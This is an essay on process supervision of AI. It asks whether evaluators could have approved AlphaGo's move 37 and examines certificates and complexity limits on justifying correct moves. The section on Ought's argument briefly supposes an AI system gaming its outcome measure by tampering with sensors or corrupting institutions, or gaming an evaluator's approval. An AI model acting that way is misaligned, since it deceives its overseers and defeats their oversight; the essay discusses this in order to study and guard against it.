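# Correct Steps Without Short Reasons: Search, Intuition and Step-by-Step Grading

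## Grading steps, and a Go move that looked like a mistake

Step-by-step grading is used to train and supervise AI systems. An evaluator, which may be a person, a group or another model, judges each step of a system's work separately. A step may be a line of reasoning, an action by a software agent or a move in a game. The method relies on the evaluator recognising good steps, but strong AI systems sometimes take steps that look like errors to experts at first and turn out well. The best-known case is a move in the board game Go. Professionals were commentating on the game live, so there is a good record of what they thought before anyone knew the result.

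### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in a five-game match in Seoul. Early in the second game, on 10 March, Lee placed a white stone on the right-hand side of the board, four lines in from the edge. AlphaGo, playing Black, replied with move 37, placing a stone diagonally next to Lee's, one line further in.

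Players call this a shoulder hit. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, explained that Go players learn from a young age to make it only on the third or fourth line. AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Players avoid the fifth line because territory is easiest to surround near the edge, and pressing from that high tends to give the opponent everything underneath. In *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, the computer scientist Ken Regan (2016) wrote that the stone first struck him as a beginner's move because it let White firm up the whole right side.

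Professionals also doubted the move. Michael Redmond, a commentator who holds the top professional rank of 9 dan, suspected a transmission error, and Regan reports that he named a more normal move, which would have supported Black's stones in the lower right. *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016), a magazine report from the match, quotes one commentator calling AlphaGo's move "a very strange move" and another saying "I thought it was a mistake." Lee took about 15 minutes to reply. The move also puzzled DeepMind's own staff. Marc Lanctot, who helped build the program and was watching in the London office, told Dharna and colleagues that the coworker narrating the game stopped short when the move appeared, and that people in the room spent the next hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan might be.

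The exception was Fan Hui, a three-time European champion who had lost 5–0 to an earlier version of AlphaGo in October 2015 and then joined the team as an adviser. He too found the move odd, but within about ten seconds he saw how it worked with the black stones already on the board. "It's not a human move," he said, and he kept calling it beautiful.

After the game, Silver checked the program's calculations in the control room. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing move 37 at one in ten thousand. Google repeated the figure in its statement after the match, and gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won. So a move with a probability that low is rare, but a human can still play it.

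Go players soon came to admire move 37, and they still do. Lee lost the game at move 211 and later said that move 37 had changed his mind about AlphaGo. He had thought it merely calculated probabilities, but Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* quotes him as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." DeepMind's co-founder, Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls the move decisive and says that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. According to Silver, players now consider the fifth-line shoulder hit a reasonable move.

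Calling move 37 "decisive" is probably too strong. Regan cites an expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches after it. In remarks published in Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), Yoo Changhyuk, another 9-dan professional, blamed the defeat on mistakes Lee made late in the game, when he was short of time. AlphaGo's own evaluation reportedly showed a steady advantage over the closing phase. Regan asked who, other than AlphaGo, could now check the human opinion. KataGo, a later Go engine, provided a partial answer when it analyzed the game in 2019. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), it would have played one exchange elsewhere first and then move 37.

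That is good evidence that the move was strong, but not proof. The value of a position is the result that follows if both sides play perfectly from there, and nobody can compute it for a full-sized Go board. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) estimate that a typical game lasts about 150 moves with about 250 legal choices at each, or roughly 10^360 possible sequences. When people call move 37 correct, they mean that strong programs choose it and that nobody has shown it to be wrong.

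### How AlphaGo found it

The 2016 paper describes the version that beat Fan Hui. The version that played Lee had better-trained networks but the same basic design. Three parts of that design matter here.

One is the policy network, a neural network that takes a board position and gives a probability for every legal move, without looking ahead. Silver and colleagues trained it on 30 million positions from games on an online Go server, adjusting it towards the move the human played in each position. On positions it had not seen before, it picked the expert's move 57% of the time. Its output is roughly the probability that a good human would play each move, and the one-in-ten-thousand figure comes from this network.

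The value network also takes a position as input, but it outputs a single number that estimates who will win. It was trained on another 30 million positions, each from a different game the program had played against itself and labelled with that game's winner.

Tree search is the part that looks ahead, by building a branching record of possible moves and replies. AlphaGo ran a very large number of simulated descents through this tree. When a descent reached a position at the tip of a branch, the program averaged two scores for it, one from the value network and one from a fast, rough playout to the end of the game. It then passed the result back up the branch, so that each move's score was the average over all the descents that had gone through it.

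At each fork, a descent takes the move with the highest Q + u, where Q is the move's average score so far and u is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N). P is the policy network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search therefore tends to try moves with a high P early, and a move's bonus shrinks each time it is tried. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most.

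The policy network proposes moves and the search chooses among them, and the network gave move 37 a very low probability. Suppose it gave a more natural move a probability of 30%. That move's bonus would start out 3,000 times as large as move 37's. If the two moves scored equally well, the search would have to visit the natural one about 3,000 times before their bonuses were equal. Hassabis describes the program as considering only the most promising paths, which is right as a summary, but the bonus for an unpromising move is small and never zero. Given enough descents, the search will try the move, and if the positions beyond it keep scoring well, Q comes to outweigh u and the search visits the move more often. Something like this must have happened with move 37 in Seoul.

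### Grading the step or grading the result

AlphaGo learned from two kinds of signal, which correspond to two general ways of supervising an AI system. In the self-play stage, the program received a reward of zero for every move until the game ended, and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. This is outcome supervision, which trains a system on the final result alone, so nobody had to judge individual moves. Process supervision trains a system on grades for its individual steps. The policy network's first stage of training came close to this, since each human move served as the model answer for one position, but no evaluator graded the program's own moves.

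Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a research nonprofit, argued for the second approach in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* in 2022. One of their examples is a system that advises a business on trades, product launches and hiring. Under outcome supervision, its developers train it on the company's returns, so it learns to make decisions that look good in hindsight. Under process supervision, it learns to make decisions that look good to a human supervisor, who examines each one with the help of AI tools before anyone acts on it.

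Stuhlmüller and Byun had two main reasons for preferring process. The first is that many important tasks have no outcomes to train on, or none that arrive in time. A forecast of a vaccine's effects over several decades cannot wait for its result, and neither can most decisions in government. People already rely on process in such cases. When they wrote, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its deployment plan and its modules, even though there were no similar telescopes to judge from.

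The second reason is safety. Any outcome measure that developers can write down is a stand-in for what they want, and it will not fully separate good outcomes from ones that only seem good. A capable enough system, trained hard on such a measure, may find it easier to raise the score by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing the job. If training never uses an outcome measure, the system has none to game. It can still game the evaluator's approval, so the protection is only as good as the evaluator's understanding of what it approves.

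As Ought acknowledges, the proposal depends on splitting the task into steps that people can understand, each meaningful on its own. Stuhlmüller and Byun call finding such a split the fundamental problem in building a system of this kind. They also concede that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any one measure, and that it had already outperformed structured systems in computer vision and language processing.

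Go meets half of the condition. It splits easily into steps, one stone at a time, and anyone who knows the rules can see what a move does to the board. But a person may not understand a single move well enough to grade it, and move 37 is a hard case for that reason. Stuhlmüller and Byun also sketch a compromise for the business adviser, in which a predictor of long-term results chooses among actions that look about equally good in advance. A move that looks like a beginner's error would never be among those actions. This is why people often worry that step grading limits a system to the level of its graders.

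### What an evaluator would have needed

A step is endorsable if an evaluator would approve it before seeing its result. Move 37 was endorsable, then, if an evaluator grading AlphaGo's moves one at a time would have approved it before the game continued. The commentators' reactions in Seoul suggest that an evaluator would have rejected it, but these were first impressions given on a live broadcast, not considered verdicts. The one-in-ten-thousand figure is an estimate of how often a human would play the move. It doesn't settle the question either, because people regularly approve of ideas they would never have had.

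Fan Hui's ten seconds are evidence for the opposite view, but his approval may have come partly from seeing how the stones connected and partly from knowing who had played the move. He had spent five months playing against AlphaGo and had good reason to think that a strange move from it was probably a good one. An evaluator who relies on who played a move will sometimes be badly wrong. Anyone who trusted AlphaGo's strange moves would also have approved its reply to Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, three days later. Commentators called that reply a mistake, and AlphaGo lost the game.

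The evaluator could have used a reason for the move that did not depend on trusting AlphaGo and was short enough to check while the clock was stopped. The builders in London could not supply one, at least for the first hour or two, and later attempts to explain the move were made with knowledge of how the game went. Plenty of data was available from the program. For a position from an informal game against Fan Hui, Silver and colleagues printed the policy network's probabilities, the value network's estimates, the scores from the search, the share of visits each move received, and the sequence of play the program expected. Fan Hui had played a different move from the one predicted, but he said in his commentary after the game that he preferred AlphaGo's.

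Moves like AlphaGo's move 37 mix two possible sources of correctness, search and learned intuition. Move 37 may be good because Black has a good continuation whatever White replies, and the program had looked at enough continuations to find this out. The reason for the move would then be the search tree, or the part of it that matters, and its size would make it hard for an evaluator to check. But AlphaGo stopped searching each branch long before the end of the game, and it scored the position there partly with its value network, which had learned from the results of millions of games without storing anything a person would call an argument.

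Search and intuition both contributed to AlphaGo's strength. Without search, a version of the policy network further trained by self-play won 85% of its games against Pachi, an older program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. The full program, with search, was much stronger. Their contributions to move 37 are hard to separate in Silver's account. The intuition trained on human games had almost ruled out the move. Search recovered it, but relied on the value network's intuition to judge the position at the end of every line. An evaluator who followed one of those lines to its end would have found a number rating the position, but no explanation of why it was good for Black.

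## What counts as a short justification that can be checked on the spot

Whether a step like move 37 has a short reason depends on what the reason is supposed to show. People use "correct" in at least four senses, and a reason that shows a step is correct in one sense may not show that it is correct in another.

### Four senses of "correct"

An *optimal* step is one that no alternative beats, counting speed and anything else that matters. A *value-preserving* step keeps the best result still attainable, even if another step would reach it sooner. If a chess player misses a checkmate in one and trades into an endgame that also wins by force, the trade is value-preserving but not optimal. A *logically valid* step follows from what came before it. A *useful* step brings the solver closer to the goal or makes success more likely.

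In games like chess and Go, where nothing is hidden or random, value-preservation has an exact definition. Count a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and write V for a position's value under perfect play. A move preserves the value if

V(position after the move) = V(position before it),

with both values taken from the mover's side. Perfect play means choosing the move with the highest V, so V before the move equals the best V that any legal move leads to. It follows that no move can raise the value and that at least one move always preserves it. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used this condition to label millions of chess moves, and counted a move as a blunder only if it made V worse for the player.

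The definition is precise, but it misses some differences between moves. In a lost position every move preserves the value, even one that allows immediate checkmate. Anderson and colleagues left such positions out of their data because nobody can blunder in them. They also describe a player who has two drawing moves, one of which sets the opponent much harder problems. A player who wants to win should choose that move, yet both have the same V, because V is defined by perfect play and the move's usefulness depends on who will actually play the rest of the game.

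Validity applies to claims about a chess move, not to the move itself. It matters more for written reasoning, where a valid step is often not useful. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) illustrates usefulness with the Game of 24, in which a player has to make 24 from four numbers by ordinary arithmetic. With 4, 5, 6 and 7, one solution starts with 5 + 7 = 12, then takes 12 − 6 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24. Starting with 4 + 5 = 9 is also valid, but it isn't useful because no combination of 9, 6 and 7 makes 24.

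Conversely, a language model can reason badly and still give the right answer, perhaps because it guessed the answer directly from the question. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark in which invalid reasoning behind correct answers reached 51.8% on olympiad-level mathematics problems. They also point out that some process reward models, which are trained to grade steps, learn from labels for whether each step is right, while others learn from estimates of how likely a step is to lead to the right answer. Two such graders can both work properly and still disagree about 4 + 5 = 9, because the step is correct but may not help solve the problem.

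V is infeasible to compute for most chess positions, as it is for Go, so the best available substitute is a strong program's estimate of it. The equation still helps, because a good estimate shouldn't change much when the program plays its own preferred move. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested this on 400,000 positions with Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any human. On its scale from −1 to +1, the estimate moved by more than 0.05 in 19.5% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.03%. In one position from a master-level game, the engine put Black's winning chances at 68% and recommended a rook move, then put them at 0% after the move was played, because it allowed White a mating attack. A large change proves that at least one of the two estimates is wrong, but a small change can't confirm that the move is correct,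 since both estimates may be wrong in the same direction.

### Certificates and checking budgets

To confirm a step, an evaluator needs evidence that doesn't depend on the program's judgement. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes programs that return a proof along with each answer. Its first example is deciding whether the points in a network can be coloured red or green so that every line joins a red point to a green one. An ordinary program outputs yes or no, and the user has to trust it. A certifying program that outputs yes also outputs the colouring, which the user can check line by line. If it outputs no, it also outputs a closed loop with an odd number of lines, since the colours can't alternate all the way round such a loop. The user doesn't need to know how the program found the loop, or even why every network that can't be coloured this way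 contains one.

A certificate for a move is likewise extra information c that makes a checker R(position, move, c) accept. R must never accept a wrong move, whatever c is, and it must finish within the checking budget B, which is the time and effort the evaluator can spend on one step. Sometimes c is empty because the position and the move are enough.

Without B the definition would let in almost anything, since R could ignore c and solve the whole game from scratch. McConnell and colleagues exclude this, along with the opposite case, in which the program returns a complete record of its own computation. A user could check every line of that record, but it would prove the answer right only if the program were right, which is what the user wanted to find out. They ask that a certificate be easy to check and that it be easy to see why passing the check proves the answer. They admit that "easy"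 has no exact meaning here and that borderline cases are a matter of taste. They set no limit on a certificate's length, because a limit would rule out many hard problems. Someone grading thousands of steps needs a limit anyway, and there are many results in complexity theory about what such a limit rules out.

What R has to do depends on which sense of "correct" is meant. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, recommends mechanical checks wherever possible, such as redoing the arithmetic, running a proof checker or replaying an agent's tool calls. These checks work well for validity, but they would not detect that a valid step such as 4 + 5 = 9 is a dead end.

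Whether a certificate fits within B also depends on what the evaluator already knows and accepts. An extreme example is the logician George Boolos's short, valid argument from five axioms about a function that grows very fast. As *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) recounts, a proof in ordinary first-order logic without lemmas has too many steps for anyone to write down in this universe. Boolos also gave a short proof in second-order logic, which allows general statements about properties as well as objects. According to *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (2022), Christoph Benzmüller and Chad Brown later encoded that proof and verified it in two proof assistants. The conclusion therefore has a short certificate for an evaluator who accepts second-order reasoning, but no usable one for an evaluator who insists on first-order steps without lemmas.

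### Nim: a move that one sum certifies

Nim illustrates the same point and is small enough for a person to work through. Two players take turns removing counters from heaps. A player may take any number of counters, but only from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

Suppose the heaps hold 3, 4 and 5 counters, and a system takes two from the first heap, leaving 1, 4 and 5. To check the move, the evaluator writes the new heap sizes in binary and takes their exclusive-or sum by adding each column without carrying. A column gives 1 if it has an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise.

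| Heap | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 = 011 | 1 = 001 |
| Second | 4 = 100 | 4 = 100 |
| Third | 5 = 101 | 5 = 101 |
| Exclusive-or sum | 010 | 000 |

In Nim, if the sum after a move is zero, the move wins. Charles Bouton published this rule in 1901, and it rests on two facts. First, if the sum is zero, any move makes it nonzero, because changing one heap flips at least one of its binary digits and leaves that digit's column odd, meaning it has an odd number of 1s. Second, if the sum isn't zero, some move makes it zero. The player finds the leftmost odd column, picks a heap with a 1 in it, and flips that heap's digits in every odd column. The leftmost digit to change goes from 1 to 0, so the heap gets smaller and the move is legal.

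A player who leaves a zero sum can therefore do so on every later turn. If the opponent replies to 1, 4, 5 by cutting the last heap to 2, the sum becomes 111, and reducing the 4 to 3 brings it back to zero. The heaps keep shrinking, and the empty table also has a sum of zero, so the player who keeps leaving zero takes the last counter. The move from 3, 4, 5 was also the only winning one, because just one column was odd and only the heap of 3 had a 1 in that column.

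For an evaluator who knows Bouton's theorem, c is empty and the check takes a few seconds. An evaluator who doesn't know the theorem also needs its proof, which takes perhaps ten minutes, but only once. After that, checking each new move takes one sum. An evaluator who distrusts the proof could instead make a table of every position that can arise from 1, 4, 5. The table would have 2 × 5 × 6 = 60 entries, which a patient person could finish in an afternoon. With fifty heaps of five counters, it would have 6^50 entries, roughly 10^39, while the sum would have fifty rows.

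### Chomp: a proof that a winning move exists

In Chomp, players take bites out of a rectangular chocolate bar divided into squares. A player chooses a square and eats it along with everything below it and to its right. The top-left square is poisoned, and whoever eats it loses.

In Chomp, the first player can win on any bar larger than a single square. *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (Bodwin and Grossman, 2019) gives the proof, known as strategy-stealing, in a few lines. Suppose the second player had a winning reply to every opening bite, including the smallest, which takes only the bottom-right square. Any bite from the full bar includes that square, so the winning reply to the smallest bite leaves the same bar it would have left as an opening. The first player could therefore have opened with it and won. This contradicts the supposition, so the second player has no winning reply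 to at least one opening, and since Chomp has no draws, that opening wins.

The proof shows that the first player can win, so V before the opening is +1, but it doesn't give V after any particular opening. An evaluator needs both values to check a move, so the proof doesn't certify any opening as correct. Bodwin and Grossman show that in wider families of games where the same argument works, finding the winning move is as hard as some of the hardest problems about games.

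Strategy-stealing can still prove that some moves are mistakes. On a bar with at least two rows, any opening bite in the top row either eats the poison and loses at once or leaves a smaller full rectangle. The opponent then moves first on that rectangle, so the same proof shows that the opponent can win. An evaluator can reject the bite in a few lines without knowing the opponent's winning reply.

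For some bars, a rule gives a winning move. *Structural Results for 4 x n Chomp* (2026) lists bars with one or two rows, and square bars. On a square bar, the first player bites the square diagonally next to the poison, which leaves an L with two arms of equal length. The first player then copies each of the opponent's bites on the other arm, until the opponent is left with only the poison. Two sentences are therefore enough to justify that opening, even on a 42-by-42 bar.

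A 10-by-42 bar has less than a quarter as many squares, but the same opening loses there. It leaves one arm of 9 squares and another of 41, and the opponent trims the longer one to match. Padhi (2026), in *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics*, found that this bar has exactly three winning openings, at row 5, column 36; row 7, column 30; and row 8, column 26. The evidence is a large calculation. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the code, and Padhi ran it, repeated the calculation by a different route, and checked it with a separately written program. Nobody has a rule like the one for square bars that would let a reader confirm any of these openings on inspection.

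Bars with three rows fall in between. David Gale, who introduced Chomp in this form in 1974, asked whether the winning opening is always unique, and Sheiner (2026, *Unique Winning Opening Move in Three-Row Chomp*) proved that it is for every three-row bar. The winning bite is always in the second or third row, but finding it still means working through a recurrence over smaller positions. The theorem still helps an evaluator, because once someone has certified the winning opening on a particular three-row bar, every other opening on it is known to be a mistake.

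### Short and locally checkable are different things

Padhi's bites do have a certificate, but it is a table with about 15.8 billion entries. The table labels every position that can arise on a 10-by-42 bar as won or lost for the player about to move. A position is won if at least one bite leads to a lost position, and lost if none does, so the evaluator can check any one label by looking at that entry and at most a few hundred others.

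That makes the table locally checkable, meaning that an evaluator can check each part by looking only at that part and a few related ones. *Decreasing verification radius in local certification* (2024) sets out a stricter version that computer scientists use for networks. Each point of the network carries its own certificate, and a verifier examines every point together with its surroundings out to a fixed distance. If a claim is true, there must be certificates that pass at every point, and if it is false, any choice of certificates must fail at one or more points. The red-and-green colouring works this way because a verifier can check each line without looking at the rest of the network, however large it is.

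The Nim sum, by contrast, is short but not local. An evaluator who can see all but one of the heaps may know nothing about who is winning. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) contrast this with chess and Go, where part of the board usually still gives some indication. The evaluator can make the Nim check local by writing a running total after each heap, so that each total depends only on the previous total and one new heap. This adds a line per heap. Locality therefore depends partly on how someone writes the certificate, and a longer certificate may be easier to divide among several evaluators.

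### Chess: mate in one and a quiet pawn move

Checkmate in one is among the easiest chess moves to prove correct. The evaluator can confirm from the board alone that the move attacks the king, that none of the eight or fewer squares around the king is safe, and that no piece can capture the attacker or block its line. The move is also optimal, since no win could be faster.

By comparison, in "Excelsior", a chess problem that the American puzzle-maker Sam Loyd published in 1861, White has to force mate in five moves. The solution starts by pushing a pawn from b2 to b4, which captures nothing and gives no check. Four moves later, in the main line, the same pawn reaches the far corner, promotes and gives mate. Loyd had bet a friend dinner that the friend couldn't name a piece that wouldn't give the final mate, and the friend chose this pawn as the least likely. A slower win would keep the position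 won but wouldn't solve the problem.

The certificate for the pawn move is a tree with one White move for every Black reply. If Black had twenty legal replies on each of four turns, the tree could have 20^4 = 160,000 lines. The published solution fits in a short paragraph because it uses "any" to cover most Black moves, which do nothing to stop White from moving a rook across and mating on the first rank. A practised solver sees immediately that these moves all fail. A beginner has to try them one by one, and may use up the effort allowed for checking on a certificate that the practised solver considers short.

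Quiet moves in ordinary games are usually harder to certify than Loyd's, because no forced mate is visible. A complete certificate would have to follow every reply to the end of the game. A ten-move line from an engine ends at a position the engine has only estimated, as AlphaGo's lines did.

### Certificate, explanation and faithful account

When someone asks for the reason behind a move, they may want any of three things. A certificate proves that the move is correct. An explanation helps a person understand why it is good, whether or not it proves anything. A faithful account describes what the system computed when it chose the move. (Researchers also use "faithful" for text that agrees with its source or with earlier steps. Lee and Hockenmaier list both meanings.)

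Suppose a neural network, trained on smaller bars, chooses the bite at row 7, column 30 of the 10-by-42 Chomp bar because the position resembles others in which similar bites won. The table of 15.8 billion positions is a certificate that the bite wins, though it is far too long for most budgets. It isn't an explanation, because it doesn't show a human player why the bite wins, and it isn't a faithful account, because it doesn't describe how the network chose the bite.

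Fan Hui explained move 37 by saying that the stone worked with the black stones already on the board. His explanation helped other players see the point of the move, but it didn't prove that the move was good or describe AlphaGo's calculation.

A complete log of that calculation would be accurate, but it would list a vast number of positions and scores, and a reader who finished it would understand the move no better. It also wouldn't prove the move correct, for the reason McConnell and colleagues give for rejecting records of computation. The log shows only that the program ran as designed, as it also did in the fourth game, which it lost.

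A certificate can prove that a move is correct without describing how the player chose it. In Nim, the exclusive-or sum proves that a move wins, and together with Bouton's argument it explains why. Zhou and Riis trained networks in the style of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's more general successor, to play Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The networks relied on memorised positions that they had often seen, and on larger boards their estimates of who was winning were no better than guesses. On a board with one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one, the winning opening is to remove the heap of two, because the hundred ones cancel in pairs. Zhou and Riis expect a network to memorise this opening after little training without learning to count the ones.

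If that network's output came with the exclusive-or sum attached as its reason, an evaluator would be right to approve the move, because the sum is enough to check this one step. But it doesn't show that the network will find the right move when 57 heaps are left. Anyone deciding whether to let the network play on unchecked needs to know how it chose the move.

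## What complexity theory says about proofs of correct moves

A checkmate in one and a winning move in Nim both have certificates short enough for almost any checking budget. We know of no certificates that short for most chess moves, and the obvious way to make one is to write out a reply to everything the opponent might do.

### How large a direct proof is

Suppose a chess move wins by force and the game lasts 20 more single moves after it, ten by each side, with the opponent to play next. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so assume 35 at every turn. The proof needs only one move at each of the winner's turns, because one good move keeps the win, but it needs all 35 at each of the opponent's turns, because the claim is that no reply avoids defeat.

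The opponent's first reply therefore creates 35 lines. The winner's answer makes each line longer but adds no new ones. The second reply splits each line into 35 again, for a total of 35 × 35 = 1,225. After ten replies there are 35^10 lines, or about 2.8 × 10^15. Checking them at one line per second would take about 87 million years.

A search that tried every move for both sides would have 35^20 lines, about 7.6 × 10^30. The proof has only the square root of that number because it includes just one move at each of one side's turns. In general, with b legal moves per turn and d single moves to go, the proof has b^(d/2) lines, so doubling the depth squares its size.

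Proving that a move is correct in a drawn position takes more work because it requires two trees. The first shows that the player can still secure a draw after the move. The second shows that the opponent could have secured a draw whatever the player had chosen, so the move did not give up a win.

A proof that a move wins can need far fewer than 35^10 lines. If the winner gives check on every turn and the opponent always has only three legal replies, there are 3^10 = 59,049 lines, which a computer can search in an instant. Different move orders can also lead to the same position, so a table of positions can be much smaller than a tree of lines. In Nim, a single sum replaces the whole tree. Complexity theory addresses whether other games have similar shortcuts.

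### NP, PSPACE and EXPTIME

Complexity theorists classify problems by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the input size, n. They treat growth as manageable if it is polynomial, meaning it stays below some fixed power of n, such as n^3. Exponential growth, such as 2^n, eventually overtakes every fixed power. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

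NP contains the problems whose yes answers have certificates of polynomial length that a computer can check in polynomial time. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, but a computer can check a proposed group by looking up 44,850 pairs. If no such group exists, nobody knows a comparably short way to prove it. The class coNP contains the problems whose no answers have short certificates that a computer can check quickly.

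PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. If a game always ends within a polynomial number of moves, finding the winner is in PSPACE, because a program can search the entire game tree while storing only the current line of play, then reuse that memory for the next line. EXPTIME contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, up to 2 raised to some polynomial in n.

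P is inside NP, NP is inside PSPACE, and PSPACE is inside EXPTIME. Theorists have known since the 1960s that P is smaller than EXPTIME, so at least one of these classes must be larger than the one before it, but nobody has proved which. P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. The previous month, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had considered it a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

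A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a computer can translate every other problem in the class into it in polynomial time. Complete problems are the hardest in their class, and many of them are games.

### Where the games fall

In the children's game Geography, players take turns naming places. Each name must begin with the last letter of the one before, and nobody may repeat a name. The generalized version uses any set of points connected by arrows. The players take turns moving a token along an arrow to a point it has not visited, and a player who cannot move loses. Thomas Schaefer proved in 1978 that deciding who wins is PSPACE-complete.

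The proof turns logical formulas into maps. The formulas have the form "there is a value of x1 such that for every value of x2 there is a value of x3", and so on, ending in a list of conditions that must all hold. The map begins with a chain of forks, one for each variable. The first player picks the branch at the odd forks and the second player at the even forks, so the token's route gives every variable a value of true or false. The second player then chooses a condition, and the first player must pick a variable that satisfies it. From there an arrow leads back to that variable's fork. If the first player's pick is correct, the token has already visited the point at the end of the arrow, and the second player is stuck. Otherwise the second player can move there, and the first player is stuck on the next turn.

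The first player can therefore force a win exactly when the formula is true, and every PSPACE problem translates into such a formula. The formula alternates between "there is" and "for every", just as a proof tree alternates between one move and all replies to it.

Stefan Reisch proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from a position partway through a game of Hex is also PSPACE-complete. Players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. A strategy-stealing argument like the one for Chomp shows that the first player can win from an empty board of any size with equal sides.

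Chess, checkers and Go are EXPTIME-complete on n-by-n boards. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved this for chess in 1981, and J. M. Robson proved it for Go in 1983 and checkers in 1984. A game on a large board can last for an exponential number of moves, so a program may no longer have room to store even one line of play. It can still list every position and work backwards from the finished ones, as in the Chomp table. Each chess square is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so an n-by-n board has at most 13^(n²) arrangements.

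These results depend on the rules that limit a game's length. The chess result leaves out the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side with no capture or pawn move. If that limit grows only polynomially with the size of the board, the length of the longest game does too, and chess is in PSPACE. Robson's Go result uses the basic ko rule, which forbids a player from immediately retaking a single stone when that would repeat the position.

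Since P is smaller than EXPTIME, no polynomial-time program can find the winner of every chess position on boards of every size, whether or not P equals NP. But this limit applies to finding the winner unaided, and an evaluator who receives a certificate has an easier job.

### What short certificates for every position would imply

Suppose every winning position in generalized Geography had a certificate of polynomial length that a computer could check in polynomial time. Geography would then be in NP by definition. Every other PSPACE problem would be in NP too, because its instances can be translated into Geography positions and checked using those positions' certificates, so NP and PSPACE would be the same class.

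For chess, the same argument would put all of EXPTIME inside NP. That would also prove P ≠ NP, since P is strictly smaller than EXPTIME.

Certifying moves instead of positions runs into the same problem. If every winning position had a winning move with a short certificate, that move and its certificate would together be a short certificate for the position.

Most complexity theorists think NP and PSPACE are different, and they doubt even more that NP contains EXPTIME. Nobody has proved either belief, so the claim that some correct moves have no short certificate is still conditional, though it is about as well supported as an unproved claim in this field can be.

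A move can have a certificate that is short in the theorists' sense but too long for any person to read within a checking budget. "Short" here means polynomial length, which allows a certificate of n^5 lines. If n is the 361 points of a Go board, that is about six trillion lines. The argument also assumes that the evaluator only reads what the source has written. Interactive proofs, in which the evaluator asks questions, can verify more claims.

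### From growing boards to a real move

These are all worst-case results. Theorists prove them with elaborate positions, built out of blocked pieces, that would never arise in a real game, and an ordinary position may be much easier to certify. But if NP and PSPACE differ, any checking method with a polynomial limit will fail to certify infinitely many won Geography positions, because if it missed only finitely many, a list of them could be added to the method. So nobody can promise a short certificate for every correct step, though these results don't show how often one is missing in ordinary play. Even if short certificates are usually available, that might not reassure an evaluator, who mostly needs help with the steps that have no obvious reason.

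Real chess also has a fixed board, while complexity classes describe only how difficulty grows as the board gets larger. The 8-by-8 game has about 4.8 × 10^44 positions, so a finite table could in principle settle them all, and no one has proved that a rule for that board can't fit on a page. Growth rates can also be misleading about inputs of practical size. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow a standard logic problem must be, without changing what is known about NP, PSPACE and EXPTIME. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm is just exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

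The theory makes it very unlikely that chess has a rule like the one for Nim, which works at every size. A page-long rule for ordinary chess would have to exploit some peculiarity of the 8-by-8 board, and nobody has found such a rule. The 35^10 lines of the direct proof come from the ordinary game, so they don't depend on larger boards. Much of the work people give AI systems, such as writing software, has no fixed size, so results about growth apply to it more naturally than to chess.

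An evaluator may not need proof, since most human decisions rest on strong evidence. The theorems mostly apply if that evidence must be reliable on every position, but not if it may mislead on some. For example, a checker might toss coins to decide which parts of a certificate to inspect, and err one time in a hundred. Most theorists believe that a checker without coins could do the same job, in which case the original limit would still apply.

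Sampling provides especially weak evidence that a move is correct when any refutation would be well hidden. Suppose a move loses, but only to one exact sequence of ten replies out of the 35^10 possible. A million lines chosen at random would have about one chance in 2.8 billion of including it. Chess engines do far better because they look at plausible replies first, but then the evidence is only as good as their selection of replies. That selection can fail, as it did when Leela chose a rook move that allowed a mating attack. An evaluator who wants something more dependable than samples but shorter than a proof needs a reason based on the structure of the position, or of the program that chose the move.

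### The no-coincidence conjecture

Some researchers expect such reasons to exist whenever a regularity is striking enough. The mathematician Timothy Gowers stated the general principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, there ought to be an explanation, even if nobody could turn it into a proof.

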